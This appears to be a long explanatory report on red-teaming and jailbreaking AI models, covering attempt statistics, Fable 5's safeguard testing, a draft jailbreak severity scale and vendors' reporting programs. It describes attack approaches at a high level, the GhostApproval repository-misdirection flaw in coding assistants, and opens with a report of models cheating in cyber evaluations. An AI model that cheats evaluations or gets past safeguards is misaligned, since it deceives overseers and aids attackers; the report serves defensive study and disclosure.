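Graders have to check how an agent reached a result. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capabilities.

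### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A prompt that fails once may work the next time. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting past a safeguard, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 300 attempts, it is 95%. A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts will therefore probably not stop someone who can automate hundreds of them, unless the developer notices and closes the account.

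Gray Swan's organizers saw something similar when they ran 4,700 selected attacks from the competition on 19 models. With one attempt, the models broke their rules for between 20% and 60% of the target behaviors. With ten attempts, most models came close to 100%. For ten attempts, the formula gives 89% if the single-attempt rate is 20% and more than 99.9% if it is 60%. The match is only rough, because some behaviors are easier to trigger than others.

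The same reasoning works in reverse. Suppose that all n attempts fail. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is p ≈ 3/n. A hundred failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 3%, and a thousand with up to about 0.3%.

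If p equals the bound, an attacker who makes another n attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A clean test is therefore weak evidence that the system will withstand anyone who can try as often as the testers did.

Both formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. These assumptions are reasonable for a script that repeatedly sends one prompt to an unchanged model, but not for people looking for a jailbreak.

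### Claude Fable 5 before its launch

When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) told the public that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing. The launch post did not mention that most of this effort went into a different model. As Anthropic explains in the system card, participants in the public bounty attacked Claude Opus 4.8 behind safeguards similar to Fable 5's. A smaller, private bounty covered Fable 5 itself. The card gives these results:

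| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, on the order of 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that each worked for one task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions, then sometimes several steps of an attack; no reliable completion of long tasks |
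| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one attack to the launch version, about five more on an automated technique | A working attack on a Firefox vulnerability and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on ransomware | No jailbreak |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | No task completed; inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
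| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No answers to single harmful requests |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks completed |

The 3/n rule doesn't strictly apply to the public bounty, because its 1,000 hours were not independent trials. If they were, the chance of finding a universal jailbreak in any given hour would be at most 0.3%. Even at that rate, five people each working a 40-hour week would have about a 45% chance of finding one.

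Hours of human search are not independent trials, mainly because people build on what they have learned. UK AISI's testers got answers to single questions within hours and needed about two more days to extend the method to longer attacks. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes a skilled person 30 hours of continuous work. A thousand people who try for an hour each will never find it, while 25 people who spend 40 hours each might all find it, even though both groups put in 1,000 hours.

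The attempts also overlap. By Anthropic's rough figures, participants made about 100 attempts an hour, or one every 36 seconds, so most were probably small variations on far fewer ideas. The five-hundredth variation on a hopeless idea adds almost no information. Participants also vary in skill, and a developer has to worry about the best attacker, not the average one. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, the success rate of earlier attempts no longer matters, because the method will keep working until the developer blocks it.

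The bounty also tested the safeguards less severely than real attackers would. Participants could not connect their own programs directly to the model, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic lists both limits and concedes that identity checks and the short duration reduced the number of attempts on Fable 5 itself.

The automated attacker provides better evidence, but only about whether safeguards improved against a set of short tasks. Anthropic built it from a version of Claude Opus 4.7 that does not refuse requests, and let it rewind and split tasks into small pieces. It completed 73% of the tasks against the standard Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. The drop very likely reflects better safeguards, since the attacker and the tasks stayed the same. Its size may not carry over to serious attacks. SC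 Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports that Anthropic called most of the tasks simple and unrepresentative of real use.

*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, which Anthropic published three days after the launch, reports thousands of hours of testing in total by Anthropic's staff, the US government, UK AISI and private firms. That much testing makes it more likely that the obvious approaches fail, but it doesn't give a probability.

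Researchers at UK AISI often measure how long experts need to break a system, which suits this kind of search better than a success rate per attempt. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives times of ten minutes and seven hours, presumably for the same two models. These times are comparable only if the testers, tasks and access are similar. UK AISI warned that the days it spent on Fable 5 did not measure relative robustness, because the testing window was short and it had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks. For the same reason, comparing six hours for GPT-5.5 with two days for Fable 5 does not show which model is more robust.

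### Fixing and retesting

At Microsoft, the red team finds problems and the product teams fix them. Because a fix can introduce new risks, the company put its Phi-3 models through several rounds of attacks and fixes. A good retest includes many repeats of the original attack, reworded versions of it, and harmless requests sent through the new safeguards.

Without harmless requests, a red-team exercise can make a classifier that blocks almost everything look very good. Anthropic estimated that Fable 5's safeguards would trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. But SC Media reported that Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, complained that the model rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Her complaint is compatible with Anthropic's estimate, because security researchers may trigger the safeguards more often than the average user.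 OpenAI asked a panel of outside advisers where GPT-5.5's safeguards might interfere with legitimate defensive work.

Retests also go wrong when the safeguards change after the test. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after UK AISI found a universal jailbreak. The institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its separate campaigns with outside testers. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't independently confirm that the institute's attack had stopped working. SecureBio's biological tests had a milder version of the problem because the models it tested differed slightly from the one OpenAI released. SecureBio plans to repeat the tests.

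Fable 5 had a more complete retest. After US export controls led Anthropic to suspend the model in June 2026, the company added a classifier, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, the center agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Even these results soon went out of date, because Anthropic designed the safeguards of the next version, Fable 5.1, to permit some vulnerability searches that Fable 5 had blocked.

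A team can keep successful attacks and rerun them on each new model. The organizers of the Gray Swan competition did this with two models that had not been in it, and many of the attacks worked. They intended to keep the leaderboard private, partly so that developers could not simply tune their models to resist known attacks.

### Is it for show?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) reviewed industry cases and a large body of research, and argued that it remained unclear what AI red teaming meant or what role it could play in regulation. They wrote that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", or measures that look protective but achieve little, though they accepted that companies may use it effectively in private.

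The GPT-5.5 test is hard to dismiss as theater. Outsiders broke the safeguards, and OpenAI changed them and published an embarrassing result. But the criticism still has some force, because OpenAI released to the public a repaired system that UK AISI had been unable to verify.

A different complaint about Fable 5's testing is that Anthropic released the model before UK AISI had finished. Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. By the time of its interim report, UK AISI had spent little more than two days on them and had already made partial progress. A test shorter than the expected period can reveal an early failure, but it can't show that the safeguards would have held for the whole period. Another weakness is that the figure of 1,000 hours was quoted without naming the model under attack.

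Red teaming is useful even though testers always get in eventually, because it shows how long they take. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks described Fable 5's protections to SC Media as "speed bumps rather than barricades". Anthropic has a similar stated goal. It wants any remaining jailbreak to be slow and costly enough for the company to detect it before anyone uses it at scale. The only way to find out whether a developer has achieved this is to have capable people try to break the system and time them.

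Engineering effort does seem to increase the time it takes to jailbreak a model. Davies found that general capability accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks, and credits the gains to work on safeguards. If so, a developer can't count on the next model being safer merely because it is more capable. It is hard to see how engineers could have raised the time needed to break a system from ten minutes to seven hours without people repeatedly trying to break it, though the finding doesn't prove that red teaming caused the improvement.

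## Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Suppose a developer receives two jailbreak reports. The first jailbreak gets the model to point out security holes in a small website. The second gets it to write ransomware and seems to make it do anything else the sender asks. The developer has to decide which to work on first, and whether either one justifies waking engineers or calling a government. A count of jailbreaks wouldn't help with these decisions, because it would treat the two as equal.

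Developers can't fix every jailbreak. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. This means that some jailbreak always exists, but not that it is easy to find or useful to a criminal.

After the US government restricted Fable 5 over a jailbreak report, Anthropic complained that there was no agreed standard for developers to judge which findings were urgent or for governments to decide when to act. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its program that gives selected organizations access to its strongest models for defensive security work. It published a draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) framework, in early July 2026.

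### The software precedent

Software security has the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10. The basic score depends on factors such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, needs an account or needs a victim to click on something, and on how much the attacker could then read, alter or disable. Most of these factors would be the same for every jailbreak of a public chatbot, so CVSS would barely distinguish trivial jailbreaks from serious ones. Security teams also complain that, even for software flaws, the basic score reflects how bad a flaw could be in theory, not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected machine matters. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses a decision method called SSVC. Many teams also consult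 EPSS, which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw within 30 days.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic also has a simpler way to sort jailbreaks, by what they unblock. It depends on where the company has set its classifiers. For Fable 5, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- Benign use, such as debugging or installing patches.
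- Low-risk dual use, such as scanning public systems or finding flaws that other tools can already find.
- High-risk dual use, such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) or breaking into a client's network as a paid test.
- Prohibited use, such as ransomware or sabotage of a water supply.

The company wants to block everything in the last two categories. It also blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests, and some benign ones, as a "safety margin", because a classifier set to stop only the clearly dangerous requests would miss some of them.

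A minor jailbreak, such as the one the programmer with the website would need, only gets a user into the safety margin. A narrow jailbreak may unblock something truly dangerous, but Anthropic typically considers it low to moderate in severity because the attacker can do little else with it. Universal jailbreaks concern the company most.

People use "universal" inconsistently. In Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, a universal jailbreak reliably produces forbidden answers "regardless of the input prompt". In its posts about Fable 5, the company uses the word for a prompt that unblocks an entire class of harmful behavior, so a jailbreak that worked for every kind of cyberattack but not for biological weapons would qualify. The jailbreak that UK AISI found in GPT-5.5 was universal at least in this second sense, since the institute tried it on malicious cyber requests.

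Even with a fixed definition, the label leaves out a lot. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research by one of them that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. That number is worrying, but it doesn't measure how much any of those jailbreaks would help a competent attacker.

### The four axes

Under the draft framework, a grader scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores. Anthropic says the first two axes measure what the jailbreak gives an attacker, and the other two measure how quickly it could become a real-world problem.

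| Axis | What the grader estimates | Scores low | Scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Scanners, public attack tools or weaker models can do the same | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
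| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization involve different kinds of skill. A jailbreak that takes a week of delicate prompting by someone who knows chatbots well, but then saves an experienced hacker months of work, would score low on ease and high on gain. Gain also depends on the quality of the output. If the model lists fifty possible flaws and only three are real, the attacker still needs an expert to identify those three, so the gain is smaller.

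The total places a jailbreak at one of five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means five, a critical jailbreak is 125 times as serious as a low one. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behavior across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, an old technique for inserting commands into a website's database, is CJS-0 because common tutorials already teach it.

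Two rules modify the arithmetic. The first is that a capability gain of zero ends the scoring, and the finding is CJS-0 whatever its other qualities. One way to see why Anthropic needs this rule is to treat the danger of a jailbreak as a product:

danger ≈ gain × breadth × ease × availability.

Adding the scores makes sense if each score is roughly the logarithm of one factor, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit". But a product is zero when any factor is zero, and a sum can still be high when one score is zero. Without the rule, an effortless and widely known prompt could score many points even if it only unblocked something that a free scanner already does. A zero on another axis doesn't end the scoring. For example, a jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth but may still be serious.

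The second rule is that graders may raise the calculated level but never lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of when they might raise it: one output is dangerous enough by itself, a fix is unlikely soon, or the jailbreak becomes materially worse in combination with other unfixed findings. The rule is presumably meant to stop anyone from downgrading an embarrassing result after the scores are in. But most of the judgment goes into the scores themselves, so a grader who wants a lower level can still give a lower score for capability gain. The two rules may also conflict. A jailbreak with no capability gain of its own could still be dangerous in combination with another, but the grader will already have stopped scoring and filed it as informational.

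Anthropic calls the framework an early draft and has invited criticism from academia, industry, civil society and government.

### Log4Shell then and now

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging component used in a huge number of Java applications. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to log a particular line of text. The flaw became public in December 2021 and had a CVSS score of 10, the maximum.

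In Anthropic's example, someone jailbreaks a hypothetical model so that it finds Log4Shell. Two of the three versions are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model can find the flaw, so the capability gain is very large. Other scores might be low, since the technique may work on nothing else and a trusted reporter may be keeping it secret. But a grader could still choose a level above the one given by the sum of the scores, possibly CJS-4, because Anthropic's reasons for raising the level include "a novel and difficult-to-discover critical vulnerability in widely deployed software", which closely fits Log4Shell.

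In the third version, set today, the model does essentially the same thing as in the first two, but every scanner detects Log4Shell. The capability gain is therefore zero, so the scoring stops and the same jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

The CVSS score is still 10, and both ratings are reasonable because they measure different things. A company that never patched its servers is in as much danger as it was in 2021, but the jailbreak doesn't add to that danger, because any attacker can download a scanner. The CJS rating would have fallen, probably within days or weeks of the disclosure. Criminals were still searching the internet for unpatched servers then, so a reader who took CJS-0 to mean "harmless" would have been badly misled.

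### Comparing a model with its rivals

The case for a moving baseline is that withholding something attackers can easily get elsewhere does little good and still hinders defenders. Before Fable 5, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had warned in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that today's advanced capability "may become commonplace defensive practice in the future".

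The baseline is a problem because it includes other companies' models. Anthropic made this kind of comparison for the jailbreak that led to the restrictions on Fable 5, saying that every model it tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one attack demonstration in the report. If so, the jailbreak added very little to what attackers could already do. But a developer could make the same argument simply because its competitors are careless.

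If three companies' models can all write the same dangerous exploit, and a public jailbreak exists for each model, then each company can truthfully say that its own jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, because they could use either of the other two models. All three companies rate their jailbreaks CJS-0, and none hurries to fix its model. Attackers would lose the exploit if all three models were fixed, but no company gets credit under the scale for going first. This problem mostly disappears if graders compare a jailbroken model with its rivals as they normally behave, rather than with jailbroken rivals, because a rival that refuses the request is not a tool the attacker already has.

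A fixed baseline, such as the tools available on the day of a model's release, would stop companies from excusing one another. It would also leave the Log4Shell jailbreak at its 2021 rating, and developers would soon treat routine work as an emergency. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question. For deciding how fast one company should act, the moving baseline seems better, provided the company publishes which models it used for comparison and whether their safeguards were on. When several companies have the same weakness, somebody should also rate it for all of them together.

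A smaller problem is that Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available at the time of assessment. If a developer takes three months to assess a report, those tools may have improved enough to lower the jailbreak's rating. Using the tools available on the date of the report instead would remove any reward for being slow.

### How publication raises the rating

A jailbreak gets the full score for discoverability if someone has posted it online, and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity level, although the model hasn't changed.

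Scoring a jailbreak higher once its prompt is public is a sensible guide to urgency, since thousands of people can use a public prompt at once. CVSS has a similar optional adjustment for whether working attack code is in circulation. But scoring this way gives a researcher who thinks the developer is ignoring a report a reason to post the prompt, because that is sure to raise the score. For Fable 5, money doesn't currently add to this incentive, because Anthropic's reporting program for cyber jailbreaks pays nothing. If a program paid by CJS level, researchers who kept their prompts private would earn less than those who published them.

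The draft is also ambiguous about how to score an easy jailbreak that only one person has reported. It could get the full score for being "so easy to find that it might as well be public", or zero because the reporter is keeping it confidential. The full score is safer because someone else could find the same jailbreak even if the reporter tells no one. Project Zero adopted its disclosure deadlines partly because attackers kept finding the same bugs as Google's researchers.

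It would probably be clearer to rate separately how much damage a jailbreak could do and how soon that damage is likely to happen. Software security already does something similar, using CVSS for a vulnerability's severity and EPSS for the likelihood that it will be exploited soon. Publishing a jailbreak would then raise its urgency rating without raising its damage rating.

### Only cybersecurity

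The CJS framework covers only cybersecurity. Anthropic was responding to a dispute about cyber capabilities, and cybersecurity is also the easiest place to start, because a grader can run a scanner or a rival model and see whether it finds the same flaw. It is harder to check whether a jailbroken model's advice on a pathogen goes beyond what a trained biologist could work out from the literature.

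But the same jailbreak can work on more than one subject. 0DIN, a bug bounty program for generative AI that Mozilla started, has its own scoring tool, JEF. It first covered two kinds of drug and chemical weapon synthesis, copyright and political censorship. In March 2026, after a year of sorting real submissions, 0DIN added topics including fentanyl and anthrax because attackers kept using the same technique on new subjects. A CJS grader who counts only offensive cyber tasks would underrate the breadth of such a technique.

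Some harms closer to computer security also fall outside the CJS scale. Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover fraud and scams that involve no malware, though separate classifiers may. If the freelance programmer in Leeds gets a chatbot to write convincing scam e-mails, the scale probably doesn't cover the finding. It also doesn't clearly cover a customer talking an airline's chatbot into an undeserved refund, because that costs the airline money but doesn't help anyone hack.

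A more general objection, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, is that the four axes leave out what the jailbroken model is connected to. The same technique is a minor problem in a customer service chatbot but a crisis in an agent that can change a company's live systems. According to the newsletter, most organizations will probably skip the work of adjusting the scores to their own circumstances, as they did with CVSS.

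### Who does the grading

Developers normally grade jailbreaks of their own models. This is practical because they can rerun the prompt on the exact version of the model, check whether monitoring detected the attempt, and start on a fix without waiting for a committee. It also means fewer people see a prompt that might be dangerous.

The developer, however, has a lot to lose from a high rating. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies like to advertise how well their models withstood outside testing, and a serious jailbreak undermines that claim. They add that the rubrics are often secret and differ so much that one company's most serious finding "might barely raise an eyebrow" at another. Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers, and in its experience they listen but dispute the severity. These accounts come from people who report jailbreaks and have their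 own reasons to think their findings are important. The developers' conflict of interest is clear, but this testimony doesn't establish how often they underrate a finding.

Anthropic's own conduct shows how hard the two motives are to separate. While contesting the restrictions on Fable 5 in June, Anthropic said that the jailbreaks reported to it were either entirely benign or minor findings with "no Mythos-specific uplift" (capability gain). A few weeks later, it published a framework, drafted with others and proposed as an industry standard, that treats a jailbreak with no capability gain as having no severity. The principle is defensible, as the Log4Shell example shows, but Anthropic had just used the same argument to defend itself.

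Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the framework and want other developers to join the work on it and extend it to other catastrophic risks. They also want every developer to publish a rubric detailed enough for an outside expert in the field to apply. A researcher who disagreed with a rating could appeal to an independent expert. The company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and it would have to include such cases in published statistics, so repeated underrating would somewhat damage its reputation. In the longer run, the clearinghouse they propose would grade reports against a common standard, and outside specialists would check the dangerous output.

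Publishing a rubric is the easiest of these measures, and Anthropic has largely done so for cybersecurity. A rubric alone does little about self-grading, because the company still decides how large the capability gain is. Appeals would help more, because researchers will mostly appeal ratings they think are too low, and a self-interested developer is likely to err in that direction. An outside grader could also guard against researchers who exaggerate, but would need the prompt, the full output, access to comparable models and people skilled enough to judge the result. Such people are scarce and already in demand as testers.

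The newsletter Resilient Cyber calls for an independent body to maintain the scale, preferably OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks. OWASP was already developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), then at version 0.8, which also covers problems such as poisoned training data and misbehaving agents. The newsletter's author is a founding member of AIVSS and acknowledges the bias. People from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are founding members too, so moving the scale to OWASP would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

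A small experiment could show how much it matters that developers rate jailbreaks of their own models. Several developers and an outside panel could each rate the same set of old jailbreaks that no longer work, including some that affected each developer's models. If the developers agreed with the panel about jailbreaks of their rivals' models but rated those of their own models one level less serious, there would be a strong case for outside graders.

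## Where to report a jailbreak, and on what terms

In late 2026, someone with a working jailbreak may be able to submit it for a $50,000 reward, or may have only an unpaid program, an e-mail address or the thumbs-down button under the model's answer. The options depend on the model's developer and the subject the jailbreak unblocks, and much less on the jailbreak's severity. Developers built most of their reporting channels for security flaws, and the few they have built for jailbreaks mainly cover biology and hacking.

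### What 264 vendors accept

The broadest evidence is a study of 264 AI vendors by Piao and colleagues. They took the vendors from product lists in nine categories published by Gartner, a market research firm. For each vendor, they searched bug bounty platforms, the company's website and its security.txt file, a standard place for a website to list its security contact. They found that 40% of vendors ran bug bounties, 16% took reports without paying for them, 8% gave little more than a contact address, and 36% had no disclosure channel.

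Companies that build models did much better, and only 8% lacked a channel. Among data science platforms, 68% lacked one, perhaps because outsiders have a harder time reaching those products to attack them.

A company with a channel may still not want AI reports. Only 48 of the 264 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI risks in their policies at all. The researchers recorded which kinds of flaw these policies accepted and which they refused:

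| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond a user's authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Extracting (copying) the model | 9 | 1 |
| Poisoning the training data | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors mostly accept reports of flaws that would hurt them or their customers. Google, for example, explains its interest in reports of model theft by saying that it would lose intellectual property. Jailbreaks mostly harm other people. But the flaws near the top of the table are also easier to prove, so we can't tell from the counts whether vendors care more about who is harmed or about how easily they can check the report.

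When explaining why they refused reports of AI flaws, eight vendors said they wanted a demonstrable impact, seven said the behavior was to be expected from a model, and four said the risk was low. Only two said that no patch was possible, which is surprising given how hard jailbreaks are to repair.

Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three groups. They called 46 proactive because these companies explain what to do with an AI report, even if only to say that it earns no reward and belongs at a different address. Another 103 either refuse AI reports or have no reporting channel. The largest group, 115 companies, accepts security reports but doesn't mention AI. Someone who sends a jailbreak to one of these companies can't tell from the policy whether it will reach anyone who works on the model.

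Bounty programs that cover AI flaws don't obviously pay less for them than for other flaws. Of 33 programs with public prices for AI flaws, 20 used the same rates as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

The study covers what companies publish, not how they treat the reports they receive, and its data end in August 2025. The largest developers have changed their terms since then.

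### GhostApproval, a security flaw for comparison

In July 2026 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw, which it named GhostApproval, in six AI coding assistants. These assistants ask the programmer for permission before they change a file. Wiz found that a malicious code repository could make this request misleading, so that the programmer approved what looked like an edit inside the project but the assistant wrote to a file elsewhere on the computer. In the worst case, an attacker could then run code on the programmer's computer.

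The vendors disagreed about what Wiz had found, as *Policy Pulse* reported that month. Amazon and Cursor released fixed versions, and each flaw received a number in CVE, the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. Google had fixed its assistant, Antigravity, and was waiting for a CVE number. Augment and Windsurf were still working on the problem. Anthropic disputed that the problem was a vulnerability, though it had added a warning about such misdirected files to its assistant, Claude Code, nine days before it received Wiz's report.

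So even an ordinary security flaw can end in an argument about whether the product is working as intended. The argument mattered less here than it would for a jailbreak. Wiz could show which file had changed, the victim was a customer who had been tricked, and engineers could write a specific check and name the version that contained it. Claude Code users were warned regardless of how Anthropic classified the flaw. With jailbreaks, the classification usually comes first and determines whether any reporting channel will accept the report.

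Wiz was also free to tell all six vendors and then publish. Someone who has signed one company's confidentiality agreement may not be free to do the same with a jailbreak that works on six companies' models.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has three bounty programs, and only one is meant for jailbreaks. The one that pays the most is for conventional security flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that an exceptional critical flaw can now earn a base reward of up to $100,000, or $172,000 with every bonus.

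In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a second program, the Safety Bug Bounty, for reports of AI problems that don't count as security flaws. For example, it accepts prompt injections that hijack a user's agent at least half the time. Jailbreaks are normally out of scope. That is reasonable for prompts that make a model rude or extract facts anyone could find with a search engine, but the exclusion also covers jailbreaks that work every time and produce something dangerous.

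OpenAI makes exceptions, case by case, for flaws that create "direct paths to user harm" and come with "actionable, discrete remediation steps". If OpenAI read these conditions literally, few serious jailbreaks would meet both. The user is rarely the one harmed, and an outsider can't propose more training or a better classifier as a discrete step.

The third program pays for universal jailbreaks in biology. For GPT-5.5, it began as a contest to find one prompt that got the model to answer all five of OpenAI's biosafety questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to succeed. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent and raised the reward to $50,000. Partial successes may earn less, at the company's discretion.

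Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and need an existing ChatGPT account. Those OpenAI accepts must sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to reveal their findings. The company takes applications continuously but doesn't promise a decision by any date, which is a problem for someone who already has a working jailbreak and wants it fixed.

The program covers GPT-5.6 "and going forward", which should include later models. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on July 27. OpenAI tells participants about changes in scope, so an outsider can't be sure which model it is paying people to jailbreak at a given time.

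None of this helps much with a jailbreak for hacking. Before GPT-5.6's release, UK AISI found, often within hours, universal jailbreaks that let the model carry out long cyber tasks. The institute had privileged access and direct contact with OpenAI. An outsider with the same result would have had to argue for the exception in the Safety Bug Bounty or hope for an invitation to one of the private campaigns OpenAI periodically runs on particular harms.

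### Anthropic

Anthropic has more routes, and the terms differ a great deal from one to another.

Anthropic's biology bounty resembles OpenAI's. It pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets past the company's classifiers and extracts detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Anthropic uses an internal rubric to set the amount based on how detailed and accurate the answers are. Researchers apply through HackerOne and sign an NDA. Participants get free access to a copy of Anthropic's most advanced model with its current classifiers, so the bounty automatically covers the newest model. The bounty also gives them permission to test, at least through that copy.

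Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who surveyed developers' channels in August 2026, write that a researcher outside these bounties has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons directly to a developer. That is too strong for Anthropic, whose *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page, in a version from January 2026, has a form anyone can use to submit a universal jailbreak for biological threats. The page doesn't mention a reward or an NDA. It also doesn't promise a reply, so the complaint may be fair in practice. In their own experience, Barton-Cooper and Gleave needed personal contacts on the right team to get attention for a finding.

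They also describe both companies' bounties as covering all four kinds of weapon, but the companies' own pages mention only biology. A jailbreak that unblocks only answers about chemical weapons would fit neither bounty, although one that works on chemistry will often work on biology too.

The terms for cyber jailbreaks are much more open. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 after the US restrictions, it started a separate HackerOne program for them. Anyone can submit one without an NDA, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. The finder may publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other vendors, but Anthropic pays nothing. The launch announcement names only Fable 5, so someone who has jailbroken a later version should check the program's current scope.

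Biology is not obviously different enough from hacking to justify requiring permanent silence about biology jailbreaks and none about hacking ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the contrast to outside pressure. The government had just cut off access to a model over a cyber jailbreak, and Anthropic badly needed to show that it could handle such reports. The timing fits this explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that security researchers already expect to publish and would have ignored a program that forbade it. The material also differs, because a software exploit loses most of its value once everyone has patched, while instructions for making a pathogen do not.

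In the May 2026 rules for its security bounty, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations but asks people to report them by e-mail, with enough detail to reproduce the problem. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, contains the same request but gives a different address. In both documents, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days. Since that promise appears in a policy about security flaws, it may not cover e-mailed jailbreaks.

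### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google's reward program for AI flaws, launched in October 2025 with a top prize of $30,000, excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and what the company calls alignment issues. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, Google wants users to report these through the feedback functions in its products.

Google's reasons have been fairly consistent. SecurityWeek quotes the company as doubting that a reward program is "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google has also told researchers that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. Its older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* explain the underlying idea. A security flaw is a loophole that needs a fix, but an abuse risk is often part of a useful feature. Removing the feature isn't necessarily the right response, so the company needs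 protections that stop people from exploiting it at scale.

One reasonable argument against paying for every jailbreak is that a company would mostly be buying variations on ideas it already had. There can be many universal jailbreaks, and at OpenAI's current price, a hundred would cost $5 million. But bounty rules can address this problem. Anthropic pays only for novel jailbreaks, and OpenAI's contest for GPT-5.5 offered the full prize only to the first winner.

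The argument is much weaker as a reason not to have a proper reporting channel. A company can read a report without paying for it, and can learn from a jailbreak it can't fully prevent. Google says that repairs need long-term effort, but if Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks, a detailed report is worth more to Google than the company acknowledges.

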